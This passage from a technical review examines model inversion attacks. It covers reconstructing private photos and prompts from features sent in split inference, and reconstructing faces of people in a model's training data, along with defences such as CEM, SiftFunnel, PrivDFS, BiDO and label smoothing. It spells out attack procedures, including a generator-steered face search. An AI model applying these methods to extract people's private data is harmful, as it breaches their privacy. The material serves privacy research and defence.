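where g_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features z_i. Training moves features against the gradient, so the class tightens if the gradients point outwards on average. The formula doesn't establish that they do. Liu and Zhu infer the direction from the common observation that classes tighten during training. Their derivation explains why the features keep moving, but assumes that they move inwards. They did, however, measure a smaller R_c² around the transition in the smoothed network.

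In IR-152, smoothing raised the reconstruction error at block 50 from 0.057 to 0.076, while accuracy went from 90.6% to 90.8%. The smoothed and unsmoothed networks had the same number of features, so feature count can't explain the difference in error. At block 40, the smoothed network was slightly easier to invert, with an error of 0.0174 instead of 0.0182. In VGG19, smoothing barely changed the error at block 39, from 0.137 to 0.138. The benefit of smoothing depends on both the network and where it is cut. In class reconstruction, the same kind of smoothing can help the attacker.

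### Vision transformers keep their patches

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each by a token, a list of numbers that every block updates. An additional class token collects the information used for the network's answer. Liu and Zhu tested a small transformer with six blocks and 256 patch tokens. Their decoder reconstructed images accurately even from the last block, and they found no transition as long as the attacker had the patch tokens.

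The class token did behave as the theory predicts when it was attacked alone. So one part of the features can form tight classes while another part holds a nearly complete image. The phone can't withhold the patch tokens, because the server's blocks need them. After the last block, the phone could send only the class token, but by then it would have run almost the entire network.

Larger transformers show the same pattern. Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, trained a decoder for each of eleven cuts through ViT-B, a standard twelve-block model trained to classify photos. The reconstructions' SSIM was 0.89 at the second cut and averaged 0.70 over all eleven. They then attacked a model with the same architecture that had been trained to fill in missing patches, with only its last block and classification layer retrained for classification. Reconstruction stayed almost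 equally good at every depth. The layer sizes are identical in the two models, which suggests that the classifier's later layers lose detail because of how it was trained. Unlike classification, filling in missing patches requires a model to preserve every patch.

Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, inverted the final output of the patch-processing layers. The decoded images had an SSIM of 0.64 for ViT and 0.70 for DeiT III, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe. For Swin, which merges neighbouring patches, SSIM fell from 0.99 after the first of four stages to 0.47 after the last.

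They also changed the colours of objects before feeding photos to the networks. ViT's features preserved the new colours, but those of DETR, a network that locates objects, gradually lost them. When a stop sign they had painted green was reconstructed from DETR's later layers, it was red. The features no longer contained the individual detail in a readable form, so the decoder supplied the colour typical of stop signs. A tight class should protect an input in the same way. The result also shows that a convincing reconstruction can be wrong about the detail an attacker wants.

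Depth can also make the remaining information harder to locate without removing it. In the vision transformer that *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) examines, an early patch feature corresponds mainly to its own part of the image, and a late one to regions scattered across it. An attack designed for tokens that each describe one place may then fail even though the information is still there. Leggio and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure by shuffling the tokens before sending them. The ordinary decoder's average SSIM fell from 0.70 to 0.25, although the tokens were otherwise unchanged. Once they trained a second network to predict each token's original position, reconstruction was about as good as before.

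### Text at the last layer

Language models provide an even clearer case of a weak attack making representations look private. Ramesh, Murugaiyan and Dass (2026), in *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs*, trained a simple decoder to recover tokens from the hidden states of GPT-2 models. The decoder worked well on the first 40% of the layers and recovered nothing from roughly the last 10%. They concluded that such deep states carry negligible recoverable information about the input.

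Yet *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports that a gradient search using the model's weights exactly recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts from the last layer of the smallest GPT-2. SipIt recovered all 100 prompts in a direct comparison. The drop to zero therefore reflects what the simple decoder could learn, not what the states contained. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) also describes four attacks designed for the deep layers of language models.

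In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small error in a layer's output grows when an attacker works back to the layer's input, a quantity similar to 1/m. It differed greatly between layers, and common activation layers were among the easier ones to invert. Their attack recovers all tokens at once and reached 99.9% precision on medical questions put to a 30-billion-parameter model.

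In a language model, the closest thing to a class is the next word it predicts. Nikolaou and colleagues studied prompts that all led to "dog" and found that the model's internal states can stay far apart even when they produce the same prediction. Good predictions evidently don't require the model to collapse those states together.

### Same-class pairs and different-class pairs

The 2020 claim by Li and colleagues is about pairwise separation, while Liu and Zhu's argument is about within-class spread. For two inputs of the same class, both lead to the prediction that tightening the class makes the inputs harder to reconstruct, because it also brings them closer together.

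They differ on inputs from different classes. Li and colleagues' claim implies that an input becomes safer when features of other classes move closer to it, and MixCon applies that idea. VGG19 is evidence that this isn't necessary. It classifies 91.5% of the pictures correctly, so its classes remain distinguishable, but its features at block 39 reveal little beyond the class scores. UniCon and the earlier loss by Osia and colleagues had already suggested the same. Liu and Zhu's results show that an accurate classifier can hide much of the input without mixing its classes. But they didn't report the distances between class averages, so their results don't show that moving classes apart improves privacy.

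The contradiction with the 2020 claim is sharpest for the mean pairwise distance, which Li and colleagues used in their image experiments. If every feature vector has length 1, the mean squared distance between two random ones is 2 − 2‖μ‖², where μ is the mean feature vector. This equals 1.8 for ten equally common classes that have collapsed to ten perpendicular points, and 2 for features spread evenly in all directions. The two averages differ by only 10%, although the collapsed features reveal only the label and the spread-out ones may determine the entire picture. Nine out of ten random pairs come from different classes, so the average mostly measures distances between classes, which have little to do with hiding one input among others of its class.

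## Which other training methods limit what transmitted features reveal?

MixCon sets distances between features, which is meant to make input reconstruction harder. *DISCO* (Singh, Chopra and colleagues, 2021) instead includes reconstruction in the training. It is designed for split inference and removes some of the phone's channels, the stacked maps that a convolutional layer outputs. A small extra network scores the channels for each photo, and the phone zeroes some of them before sending the rest. During training, a simulated attacker learns to rebuild the photo from the remaining channels, while the scoring network learns to make the attacker fail and the classifier succeed. Channels often hold near-copies of the same picture, so DISCO first cuts the image into tiles and spreads them over different channels.

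On face photos, DISCO's feature pruning reduced the SSIM of a search attack's reconstructions from 0.88 to 0.38, while accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.7%. But *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) found DISCO weak against newer attacks, and *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) also reconstructs images from features that DISCO has pruned.

Another older approach penalises statistical dependence between the input and the features. *InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) describes NoPeek, a 2020 method that adds the distance correlation between the two to the classification loss. For a batch of images, this correlation measures how closely the pixel distances between pairs of images vary with the feature distances, after both sets of distances are centred. Over the whole distribution of images, it is zero only if the features are independent of the input.

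The distance correlation penalty uses the distances between pairs of features, but it doesn't pull features together. Doubling every feature distance leaves the distance correlation unchanged. Two photos can stay far apart in feature space as long as their distance there doesn't depend on how different they look. Other penalties estimate mutual information instead, and one called BiDO also strengthens the dependence between features and labels.

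### A lower limit on the attacker's error

None of these penalties shows how large an attacker's error must be. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, prove a bound that does. Suppose the attacker knows all the weights and how likely every possible photo is. The guess with the lowest mean squared error is the average of the photos consistent with z, weighted by their probabilities. If ξ is the error of that guess per input number and d is how many numbers the input has, then

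ξ ≥ (1/(2πe)) · exp(2·H(X|Z)/d),

with the entropy in natural units (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The proof has three steps:

1. The error of the best guess equals the average variance of the photos that remain possible.
2. Among all distributions with a given covariance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. High entropy therefore requires a covariance with a large determinant.
3. The determinant is the product of the variances along d perpendicular directions. A product can be large only if the average of its factors is large, so the error must be too.

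Each additional half bit of uncertainty per input number doubles the bound. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 numbers, that takes 1,536 bits.

The bound is loose when the features reveal some parts of the image much better than others. Suppose they leave Gaussian uncertainty with variance 1 in one pixel and 0.0001 in another. The best guess has an average error of 0.5, but the bound guarantees only that the error is at least 0.01. If the features determine even one direction exactly, the bound drops to zero, so the theory requires some noise in the features.

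### Estimating the redundancy in the features

Conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), the method of Xia and colleagues, trains the network to raise H(X|Z). They add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ_p to the features and approximate the features' distribution by a mixture of k Gaussian clusters. Cluster i contains a share π_i of the images and has mean μ_i and covariance Σ_i. This gives

H(X|Z) ≥ H(X) − Σ π_i · [−log π_i + ½·log(|Σ_i + Σ_p| / |Σ_p|)],

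where the bars denote determinants. The first term in the square brackets is the information about which cluster the image belongs to. The second is the redundancy, which measures roughly how many distinguishable positions fit inside a cluster, given the noise.

If the noise in a single feature has a standard deviation of 0.025 and the cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5, the redundancy is 4.3 bits. Reducing the cluster's standard deviation to 0.05 lowers the redundancy to 1.2 bits, and reducing it to 0.005 lowers the redundancy to 0.03 bits.

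The bound resembles Liu and Zhu's bound, which is based on within-class spread, but it uses fixed noise instead of rounding error. This removes the problem with scale, because shrinking the features while the noise stays the same does destroy information.

The loss L_C is the sum in the bound. Training minimises L_D + λ·L_C, where L_D is the loss of an existing defence, including its classification loss, and λ is usually 16. Before each pass through the training data, the program fits the clusters to the features of all the images. For each batch, it assigns features to the nearest cluster mean, updates the shares and covariances, and backpropagates the combined loss.

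H(X) doesn't depend on the network, so it can be ignored during training. But nobody knows its value for real photos, so the theorem can't be used to calculate the guaranteed error. Xia and colleagues checked the relationship by training networks with different amounts of noise, and found that a decoder's error rose roughly exponentially with the estimated entropy. This is weak support for the estimate, because more noise would raise both anyway.

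### What CEM does to the three kinds of separation

Because L_C doesn't include the cluster means, CEM tightens clusters without directly moving them together or apart, while the classification loss keeps different classes distinguishable. Xia and colleagues say that, ideally, the distance between cluster means is large compared with the noise, and the noise is large compared with the clusters' spread. MixCon instead moves different classes closer together.

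L_C brings pairs within a cluster closer together, but its effect on R_c², the within-class spread, is less certain. Xia and colleagues use three times as many clusters as classes and fit them without labels, so one cluster could hold dark pictures from several classes. When a class's images fall into different clusters, its spread also depends on the distances between those clusters, which L_C does not constrain.

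A determinant also treats directions differently from a sum of squared distances. In a cluster with variances of 100 and 1 in two directions and much smaller noise, reducing the second variance to 0.01 removes 3.3 bits of information but lowers the total spread by only 1%. CEM could therefore hide much of the input while R_c² barely changes. Xia and colleagues did not report pairwise distances, distances between class averages or within-class spread, so all of this is inferred from the loss, not measured.

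### Accuracy and error with and without CEM

The main tests split VGG11, an image network, after its second convolutional layer, so the phone does about 10% of the computation. The attacker has the weights and the full training set. Without a defence, accuracy was 91.86% on CIFAR-10 and 86.69% on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces. The decoder's MSE on new images was 0.0014 and 0.0011, respectively. All the defences in the table also include a narrow layer of eight channels.

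| Data | Defence that CEM is added to | Accuracy without / with CEM | Decoder's MSE without / with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Narrow layer only | 90.87% / 90.69% | 0.0041 / 0.0058 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance correlation | 89.52% / 89.80% | 0.0082 / 0.0093 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise and simulated attacker | 87.78% / 87.62% | 0.0336 / 0.0355 |
| FaceScrub | Narrow layer only | 85.12% / 85.00% | 0.0025 / 0.0035 |
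| FaceScrub | Noise and simulated attacker | 80.14% / 80.33% | 0.0155 / 0.0211 |
| CIFAR-100 | Narrow layer only | 68.43% / 68.42% | 0.0007 / 0.0059 |

CEM raised the reconstruction error in every case with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the defence it was added to provided most of the protection and caused nearly all of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, noise and a simulated attacker together multiplied the error by 24, and CEM then raised it by another 6%. When CEM was added to the narrow layer alone, the typical error was 8% of the brightness range and the SSIM was 0.81, which is still a good reconstruction. Averaged over seven defences, CEM raised the error by about 40% on FaceScrub, a dataset of faces, compared with 12% on CIFAR-10.

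A second attack weakens the evidence for the apparent eightfold improvement on CIFAR-100. It trained a decoder together with a network that scores how real the decoder's images look, and ran for 150 rounds instead of 50. Its error with CEM was 0.0020, a third of the ordinary decoder's, so the features evidently contained more of the image than the first attack had recovered.

### Which factors decide an attack's success?

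Liu (2025), in *Information Sifting Funnel*, proposes a criterion for how hard it is to reconstruct an input X from its features Z in split inference, and a defence called SiftFunnel based on it. The criterion has four factors: the mutual information I(X;Z), the conditional entropy H(X|Z), the feature entropy H(Z), and δ(z), the average number of nonzero features. An attack should get harder as H(X|Z) rises and the other three fall.

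Only two of these are independent. Without noise, the input determines the features, so I(X;Z) = H(Z) and H(X|Z) = H(X) − H(Z). For a given set of inputs, fixing H(Z) fixes all three.

Liu connects them to the attack through Fano's inequality, which says that the probability of failing to recover the exact input is at least

(H(X|Z) − 1) / log₂(number of possible inputs).

For a colour photo of 64 by 64 pixels, the denominator is 98,304. If the features leave 1,000 bits of uncertainty, the attacker fails at least 1% of the time. But a reconstruction counts as a failure even if only one pixel is slightly wrong. Xia and colleagues' bound on squared error is more relevant to an attacker who wants a recognisable picture.

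Counting nonzero features doesn't measure information, as Liu acknowledges. In one test, randomly dropping 80% of the features reduced the count, δ(z), from about 32,500 to 6,500 and severely reduced the classifier's accuracy, yet a decoder still reached an SSIM of 0.95.

Liu's argument also relies on pairwise separation. If two different images have nearly the same features, a decoder is trained to produce different outputs from nearly the same input. Li and colleagues have a similar intuition.

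### The terms of the SiftFunnel loss

The loss is

λ₁·KL + λ₂·dCor(X, Z) + λ₃·Pearson + τ·‖z‖₁,

with λ₁ = 3.5, λ₂ = 0.8 and λ₃ = 0.6 in the CIFAR-10 tests, and τ below 0.01.

- KL measures the mismatch between the network's answer and a smoothed label. With ten classes, the target is 0.685 for the right class and 0.035 for each of the others.
- dCor is the distance correlation that NoPeek uses.
- Pearson is the average squared correlation between pairs of feature channels, so it discourages channels from repeating each other.
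- ‖z‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the features, which pushes small ones to zero and lowers δ(z).

SiftFunnel also changes the network. The last layers on the phone narrow to a quarter of the channels and then further. Attention modules give more weight to the channels and positions that matter for the task, and an extra module on the server widens the features again. In the smaller of the networks tested, the part on the phone shrinks from 299,520 parameters to 14,911.

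The Pearson term may work against the stated aim of lowering H(Z). If two Gaussian features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, removing the correlation raises their joint entropy by 1.2 bits. But removing the term made reconstruction easier in Liu's tests, so the term seems to help for some other reason.

### SiftFunnel's results and an attack through the server

Liu's MSE values are three times those calculated from the PSNR values, as in Liu and Zhu's study. The values below are divided by three so they can be compared with those for CEM. The "matched" decoder mirrors the phone's modified layers, and the "unmatched" decoder is built for the original design.

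| Network and data | Accuracy without / with SiftFunnel | MSE without defence | MSE, unmatched decoder | MSE, matched decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 88.28% / 85.49% | 0.0006 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 90.43% / 88.43% | 0.0003 | 0.065 | 0.093 |
| Small CNN, FaceScrub | 88.31% / 85.39% | 0.0006 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

The protection is large compared with no defence, although the matched decoder still reached an SSIM of 0.83 on faces. The ResNet-18 figures overstate the protection. Liu and Zhu's decoder, which received only ten class scores, had an error of about 0.056 on the same kind of pictures. The server always has the class scores, so an error of 0.093 means the decoder failed to use the information available to it.

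Another of Liu's tests confirms this. A decoder given the features after the server's widening module had an error of 0.017 on ResNet-18, with an SSIM of 0.82. The server computes those features from z, so they can't contain any information about the photo that isn't in z. A decoder given z could therefore achieve an error of 0.017 or lower, less than a fifth of the error in the main result.

Liu also removed one component at a time. Without the distance correlation, the matched decoder's error fell from 0.093 to 0.009, the largest drop from removing any component. Without the funnel, the error was 0.020 and accuracy was 90.33%, almost the same as with no defence. Since the complete method has an error of only 0.017 under the better attack, the funnel may save computation on the phone without adding much privacy.

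The mutual information estimates are hard to interpret. Without a defense, the small CNN scored 0.06 and ResNet-18 scored 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a decoder recovered the pictures almost perfectly from both. So although SiftFunnel halved the ResNet-18 score to 0.48, that drop is weak evidence of better privacy.

The distance correlation term weakens the link between the distance between two photos' pixels and the distance between their features. The ‖z‖₁ term shrinks every distance by drawing all the features towards zero, but without noise, this alone doesn't erase information. No term brings the class averages together relative to their spread. Liu expects label smoothing to make classes slightly more compact, and removing it along with the KL term did lower the error to 0.028. But Liu reported neither R_c² nor any distance between features, so tighter classes are a plausible but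 untested explanation.

### Dividing the features among servers

CEM and SiftFunnel try to remove information before the features leave the phone. *From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents PrivDFS, which instead divides the information among several servers. The phone runs one convolutional layer, transforms the features and sends a different share to each of three servers. Each server runs its own network on its share, and the phone combines the three outputs into an answer. The servers must not pool what they receive. The attacker lacks the phone's weights but can query the phone to collect pairs of images and shares.

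An attack using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, reached an SSIM of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 with all the features and 0.43 with one PrivDFS share. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 92.5% with PrivDFS. On faces, SSIM fell from 0.84 to 0.13 and accuracy from 91.3% to 90.8%. Getting similar protection on CIFAR-10 by cutting an ordinary network later required 70 times as much computation on the phone.

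Restricting access explains only a small part of the protection. Most of it, and most of the lost accuracy, came from moving patches of the image around. Before dividing the features, the phone also blurs them, mixes and shuffles their channels, and adds noise. When Liu, Wen and colleagues skipped all these steps and gave each server a third of the channels, SSIM was still 0.89. When they kept every step except moving the patches, SSIM was 0.91 and accuracy rose to 96.4%.

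Each of the three branches alone classified CIFAR-10 pictures at about chance level (8.5% to 10.8%), while all three together reached 92.5%. Chance-level accuracy doesn't show that a share contains almost no information about the photo. In a version where a secret key determines the scrambling, an attacker with the whole training set reached an SSIM of 0.77 with the right key and 0.19 with the wrong one. Training for many possible keys reduces accuracy, which fell to 85.0% with sixteen.

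PrivDFS does not use a training loss on feature distances, and Liu, Wen and colleagues did not measure those distances. In the combined shares, the classes may be as well separated as in ordinary features, and just as tight or spread out.

### Distance, entropy or access

InfoDecom provides a rare test of a loss that controls only distance. One of its terms is the average squared distance between the features of randomly paired images, regardless of class. This equals twice the total variance, so minimizing it shrinks both the spread within classes and the gaps between them. InfoDecom also removes the strongest low-frequency parts of the image and adds noise. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues measured an accuracy of 73.3% and an MSE of 0.0843 with the distance term, compared with 74.5% and 0.0835 without it. Making the term 60 times stronger reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 59.6% but raised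 the MSE by only 8%.

How InfoDecom sets its noise helps explain this. The phone calculates the noise from the Jacobian to reach a fixed level of leakage, so the noise shrinks if training shrinks the features, whereas CEM's noise stays fixed.

| Method | What it controls directly | Pairwise separation | Between-class separation | Within-class spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixCon | Distance | Moves towards a set value for pairs from different classes | Tends to fall | Tends to fall |
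| InfoDecom's distance term | Distance | Falls for all pairs | Falls | Falls |
| CEM | An estimate of entropy | Falls within clusters | No direct effect | Falls if clusters match classes |
| SiftFunnel | Dependence on the input, and feature size | Follows pixel distance less closely | No direct effect relative to spread | Probably falls |
| PrivDFS | Access | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |

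The entries for CEM and SiftFunnel are inferred from their losses. Testing them would take little work, since the researchers already had the features and labels needed to compute all three quantities.

Each kind of control fails in a different way. A smaller distance hides nothing if the noise shrinks with it or the attacker has exact features. An entropy estimate can be wrong about what the features contain, although real uncertainty about the input would limit every attacker, whatever their computing power. Restricted access depends on the servers' operators and ends as soon as they share what they have received.

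## Does class separation expose the training data stored in a model?

In class reconstruction, the attacker has only the trained model and the label of a class. The relevant quantities are the separation between classes and the spread within each class, mostly in the last feature layer, which the network uses to compute its class scores.

Class separation might well help this attacker. The attacker tries to reconstruct Ann's face by looking for an image that the network confidently classifies as Ann, and that image will resemble her only if the network distinguishes her from other people.

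### Steering an image generator

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, compared two such searches against face recognisers trained on 1,000 celebrities. The older search changes the pixels directly. The networks assigned its images to the right person, but the images were meaningless patterns, and its attack accuracy was 0%. The new search moves through the outputs of an image generator instead:

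1. The attacker collects public photos of other people and uses them to train two networks. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers v, called a code, into a face. The discriminator D scores how real a face looks.
2. The attacker picks a random code and feeds the face G(v) to the target network, which gives a probability p that it shows the chosen person.
3. The attacker uses the gradient to change v slightly, so as to reduce −D(G(v)) − 100·log p.
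4. The attacker repeats this for 1,500 steps from each of five random codes and keeps the face with the highest p.

The discriminator keeps the face realistic, while the target network moves it towards the chosen person. None of the 1,000 celebrities appeared in the public photos, so everything specific to them had to come from the target network. Attack accuracy was 28% for VGG16, 44% for ResNet-152 and 46% for face.evoLVe, a specialised face recogniser, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

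The steering works well if the probability for Ann rises gradually as the face becomes more like hers. If the network assigns Ann a probability of 99.99% for any face with her haircut, the search stalls at the first such face, because the probability can hardly rise any further.

Pairwise separation also has a role in this attack. While training the generator, Zhang and colleagues rewarded it for a large value of

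‖F(G(v₁)) − F(G(v₂))‖ / ‖v₁ − v₂‖,

where F computes the target network's features. If all generated faces had the same features, the network could not indicate which of them looked most like Ann. The attacker therefore benefits when features lie far apart, as in the 2020 claim by Li and colleagues, but the distances are between faces that the attacker generates, not between the private photos.

### The predictive-power theorem

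Zhang and colleagues also proved a link between a model's vulnerability and its predictive power. In the simplest case, the predictive power of model f for class y is

U_f(y) = the average of log p_f(y|x) − log p_f(y) over the true images x of the class.

Here p_f(y|x) is the probability the model gives class y for image x, and p_f(y) is its average over all images, weighted by how common each image is. U is large when the model gives Ann's photos a much higher probability of being Ann than it gives other faces.

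An ideal attacker would use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each image is, given the class:

p_f(x|y) = p_f(y|x) · p(x) / p_f(y),

where p(x) is how common the image is in general. Taking logarithms and averaging over the true images of the class gives

D_f(y) = D₀(y) − U_f(y).

D_f is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the true distribution of the class's images and the attacker's. D₀ is the mismatch for an attacker who ignores the model. Since D₀ does not depend on the model, any increase in U reduces D_f by the same amount. So if one model has at least as much predictive power as another for every class, the ideal attack on it is at least as accurate.

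Suppose that 10% of people have red hair and that Ann is one of them. Model 1 gives red-haired faces a 90% probability of being Ann and other faces 1%. An attacker who applies Bayes' rule gets a 91% probability (0.09/0.099) that Ann has red hair. Model 2 gives 50% and 5%, so the attacker gets only 53%.

The theorem assumes that the attacker knows p(x) and applies Bayes' rule exactly. In the general version, the attacker may also know a harmless part of the image, such as the background, and all the probabilities are conditional on it. A real attack searches for a single high-probability image and may fail to find one. Still, when Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training photos and two common training techniques, attacks generally did better against models with more predictive power, measured by test accuracy.

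A network can have high test accuracy but a low U, because U also depends on confidence. For example, a network trained to recognise 1,000 people might spread its probability evenly across them when shown a stranger, and identify the right person with near certainty in 90% of cases. If it gives the right person a probability of only 10⁻²⁰ in the other 10%, U is about 3 bits, compared with 10 bits for a perfect network. An attacker with the weights can rescale the class scores to make the probabilities less extreme, which raises U even though the network has learned nothing new. A low U therefore doesn't prove that the weights contain little information about a person.

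Feature distances do not appear in the theorem at all, so between-class separation matters to the ideal attacker only if it changes the probabilities.

### How label smoothing shapes the last layer

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, tested a training method that changes both the probabilities and the features. Label smoothing with factor α replaces the usual target y, a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, by

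(1 − α)·y + α/C,

where C is the number of classes. With three classes and α = 0.3, the target becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With α = −0.3, which is negative smoothing, it becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1).

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each class score is the network's probability minus the target. For 530 people and α = 0.1, the target is 90.02% for the right person and 0.019% for each of the others. The gradient is zero when the network outputs exactly these probabilities, which happens when the right person's score exceeds every other score by 8.5. If all of Ann's photos reach this point, they have the same score differences. Their features can then vary only in directions that don't change those score differences, so they cluster more tightly.

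For α = −0.05, the target for the right person is about 105%, which no probability can reach, so training keeps pushing the right person's score up and the others down, however confident the network already is. No particular score difference is best, so the loss does not pull all of Ann's photos to one point.

Struppek and colleagues examined the last feature layer of ResNet-152 after training it on FaceScrub's photos of 530 people. Positive smoothing brought photos of the same person closer together and moved photos of different people further apart, with distances measured relative to the largest distance. With negative smoothing, the clusters overlapped more in a two-dimensional map of the features, and some photos were close to photos of other people. But the average relative distance between different people was also larger than with ordinary labels, so negative smoothing did not simply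 push the classes together. The overlap cannot have been severe, since the network still recognised 91.5% of the test photos.

### Attack accuracy with positive and negative smoothing

The attack in these tests searches the outputs of a pretrained face generator for images of 224 by 224 pixels. It starts from generator codes whose faces already score well on the target network, and keeps the resulting images whose probability stays high after small changes such as cropping. Struppek and colleagues generated 50 images per person and used the features of a separate face-recognition network to measure how far each image was from the nearest training photo of that person.

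| Data | Smoothing | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Distance to nearest training photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | None | 94.9% | 94.3% | 0.71 |
| FaceScrub | Positive (0.1) | 97.4% | 95.2% | 0.63 |
| FaceScrub | Negative (−0.05) | 91.5% | 14.3% | 1.23 |
| CelebA | None | 87.1% | 81.8% | 0.74 |
| CelebA | Positive (0.1) | 95.1% | 92.9% | 0.61 |
| CelebA | Negative (−0.05) | 83.6% | 26.4% | 1.04 |

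Positive smoothing helped the attacker on both datasets. Attack accuracy on FaceScrub had little room to rise, but the reconstructions moved closer to the training photos. The effect was stronger when the network was trained on fewer photos of each person. Negative smoothing reduced attack accuracy by 80 percentage points on FaceScrub and 55 on CelebA, and lowered test accuracy by about 3.5 points.

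The results for positive smoothing fit the idea that separated classes expose the training data, but they don't show that separation is the cause. On CelebA, positive smoothing also raised test accuracy by eight points, so the network had learned to recognise the faces better. That alone could explain why the attack worked better. A cleaner test would compare networks with equal test accuracy but different cluster shapes.

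A small experiment by Struppek and colleagues shows how smoothing can affect the search. They trained a network on points in a plane from three classes, then moved a point from one class until the network was more than 95% confident that it belonged to another.

| Smoothing | Steps needed | Where the search ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 763 | 3.23 from the nearest training point |
| Positive (0.05) | 3,113 | 0.65 from the nearest training point |
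| Negative (−0.05) | 53 | Close to the class boundary, far from the training points |

With positive smoothing, the network was highly confident only near the training points, so the search had to continue until it reached that region. With negative smoothing, the network was highly confident almost everywhere except at the boundaries, so the search met its criterion for success as soon as it crossed one. An attacker who counted steps would conclude that the negatively smoothed network was the easiest to attack, although the result revealed the least about the training data.

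A similar gap between confidence and resemblance may explain why random erasing, which blanks out patches of the training images, can work as a defence. The attack still finds images that the network accepts, but according to *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, their features differ considerably from those of the private photos.

For the face recognisers, Struppek and colleagues tested each stage of the attack separately. They used each network to select the most promising starting faces from the same pool of 10,000. The positively smoothed network yielded faces closer to the target person than the ordinary network did, and the negatively smoothed network yielded faces that were less close. When they used these faces to start attacks on the ordinary network, the results ranked in the same order, so the selection itself affected the attack.

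Label smoothing had its largest effect on the search. Successive gradients pointed in similar directions with ordinary labels or positive smoothing, but with negative smoothing they often changed direction and could be perpendicular or even opposed. The final selection of images mattered little.

Struppek and colleagues conclude that clearly separated classes guide the attacker better, while overlapping classes and unstable gradients mislead the search. The gradient measurements directly support the second part of this explanation. They also suggest that the network may still contain the faces in a form that this attack can't reach. As *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) points out, a low reconstruction rate can mean either that a model is private or that the attack failed.

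### Hiding the photo while exposing the face

Liu and colleagues found that positive smoothing had the opposite effect in split inference, making individual inputs harder to reconstruct from a late layer of one network. The two results are compatible because attackers in the two settings need different information.

Suppose a network computes two features for each photo. The first identifies the person, and its value is 3 for all of Ann's photos. The second records the angle of the head, from −1 to 1. In split inference, a photo of Ann with her head turned might give (3, 0.8). If training moves the features of all Ann's photos to (3, 0), they no longer record the angle.

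An attacker who wants to know what Ann looks like can ignore the angle and search for a face whose first feature is 3. The search may end at a stranger's face if many strangers' faces also have that value. Training that moves everyone else's value away from 3 makes any realistic face the search finds more likely to look like Ann.

Within-class spread therefore matters most for hiding an individual photo, and between-class separation matters most for finding the class. Positive smoothing changes both, so it can help an attacker trying to do one of these, recover a photo or find a class, and hinder an attacker trying to do the other. The protection in split inference is also limited when a class is a single person. The server's operator learns the label anyway and, with the whole model, can use class reconstruction to find out what that person looks like.

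Two other studies support the claim that positive smoothing removes individual detail. In *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025), networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 pictures from inputs that also contained irrelevant handwritten digits. Smoothing removed much of the information about the digits from the internal features with no significant gain in accuracy, so the removal was not just a by-product of a better classifier. *MaxSup* (2025) reports that smoothing reduced the variation within classes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Smoothing raised accuracy on ImageNet but made the features less useful for other tasks, probably because they had lost details that the original labels didn't require.

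Negative smoothing might make individual photos easier to reconstruct, even though the attack that reconstructs the class fails. It does not pull the features of one person's photos together, so the features sent in split inference may retain more of each photo. Struppek and colleagues tested only class reconstruction.

Differential privacy shows the same difference between an individual and a class. It adds noise during training to limit how much any single example can influence the model, and smaller values of its parameter ε mean stronger privacy. Zhang and colleagues attacked differentially private networks trained on handwritten digits, giving the attacker images with the centre blanked out. Even at ε = 0.1, the attack beat a method that filled the gap using public data alone. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 sometimes improved the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network prevented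 from learning individual examples may rely more on the features that a class has in common, which this attacker wants.

### BiDO and the dependence between images and features

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, designed a defence against class reconstruction called BiDO. It trains the network to minimise

L_class + λ_x · Σ d(X, Z_j) − λ_y · Σ d(Z_j, Y),

where X is the input, Y the label and Z_j the features at layer j. The function d measures statistical dependence, and the sums run over the layers. The middle term discourages features that depend on the image, and the last term rewards features that depend on the label. Without the last term, the network could satisfy the middle one by discarding everything, including what it needs for classification.

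An earlier defence, MID, penalised the dependence between the input and the network's final answer. This conflicts with the task, because a good answer has to depend on the input. When Peng and colleagues raised the weight of such a penalty from 5 to 20, test accuracy fell from about 85% to 0.15%.

The main version of BiDO measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of N photos, the calculation goes as follows:

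1. Compute the similarity K_ij of every pair of photos. A common formula gives 1 for identical photos and nearly 0 for very different ones.
2. Compute the similarity L_ij of the same pairs' features in the same way.
3. Centre the second table by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average.
4. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables, add up the products and divide by (N − 1)².

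HSIC is high when photos that look alike also have similar features. When it is computed over the whole distribution of photos with suitable similarity formulas, it is zero only if the photos and their features are independent. To measure dependence on the label, one of the similarity tables uses labels instead, with 1 for a pair from the same class and 0 for a pair from different classes.

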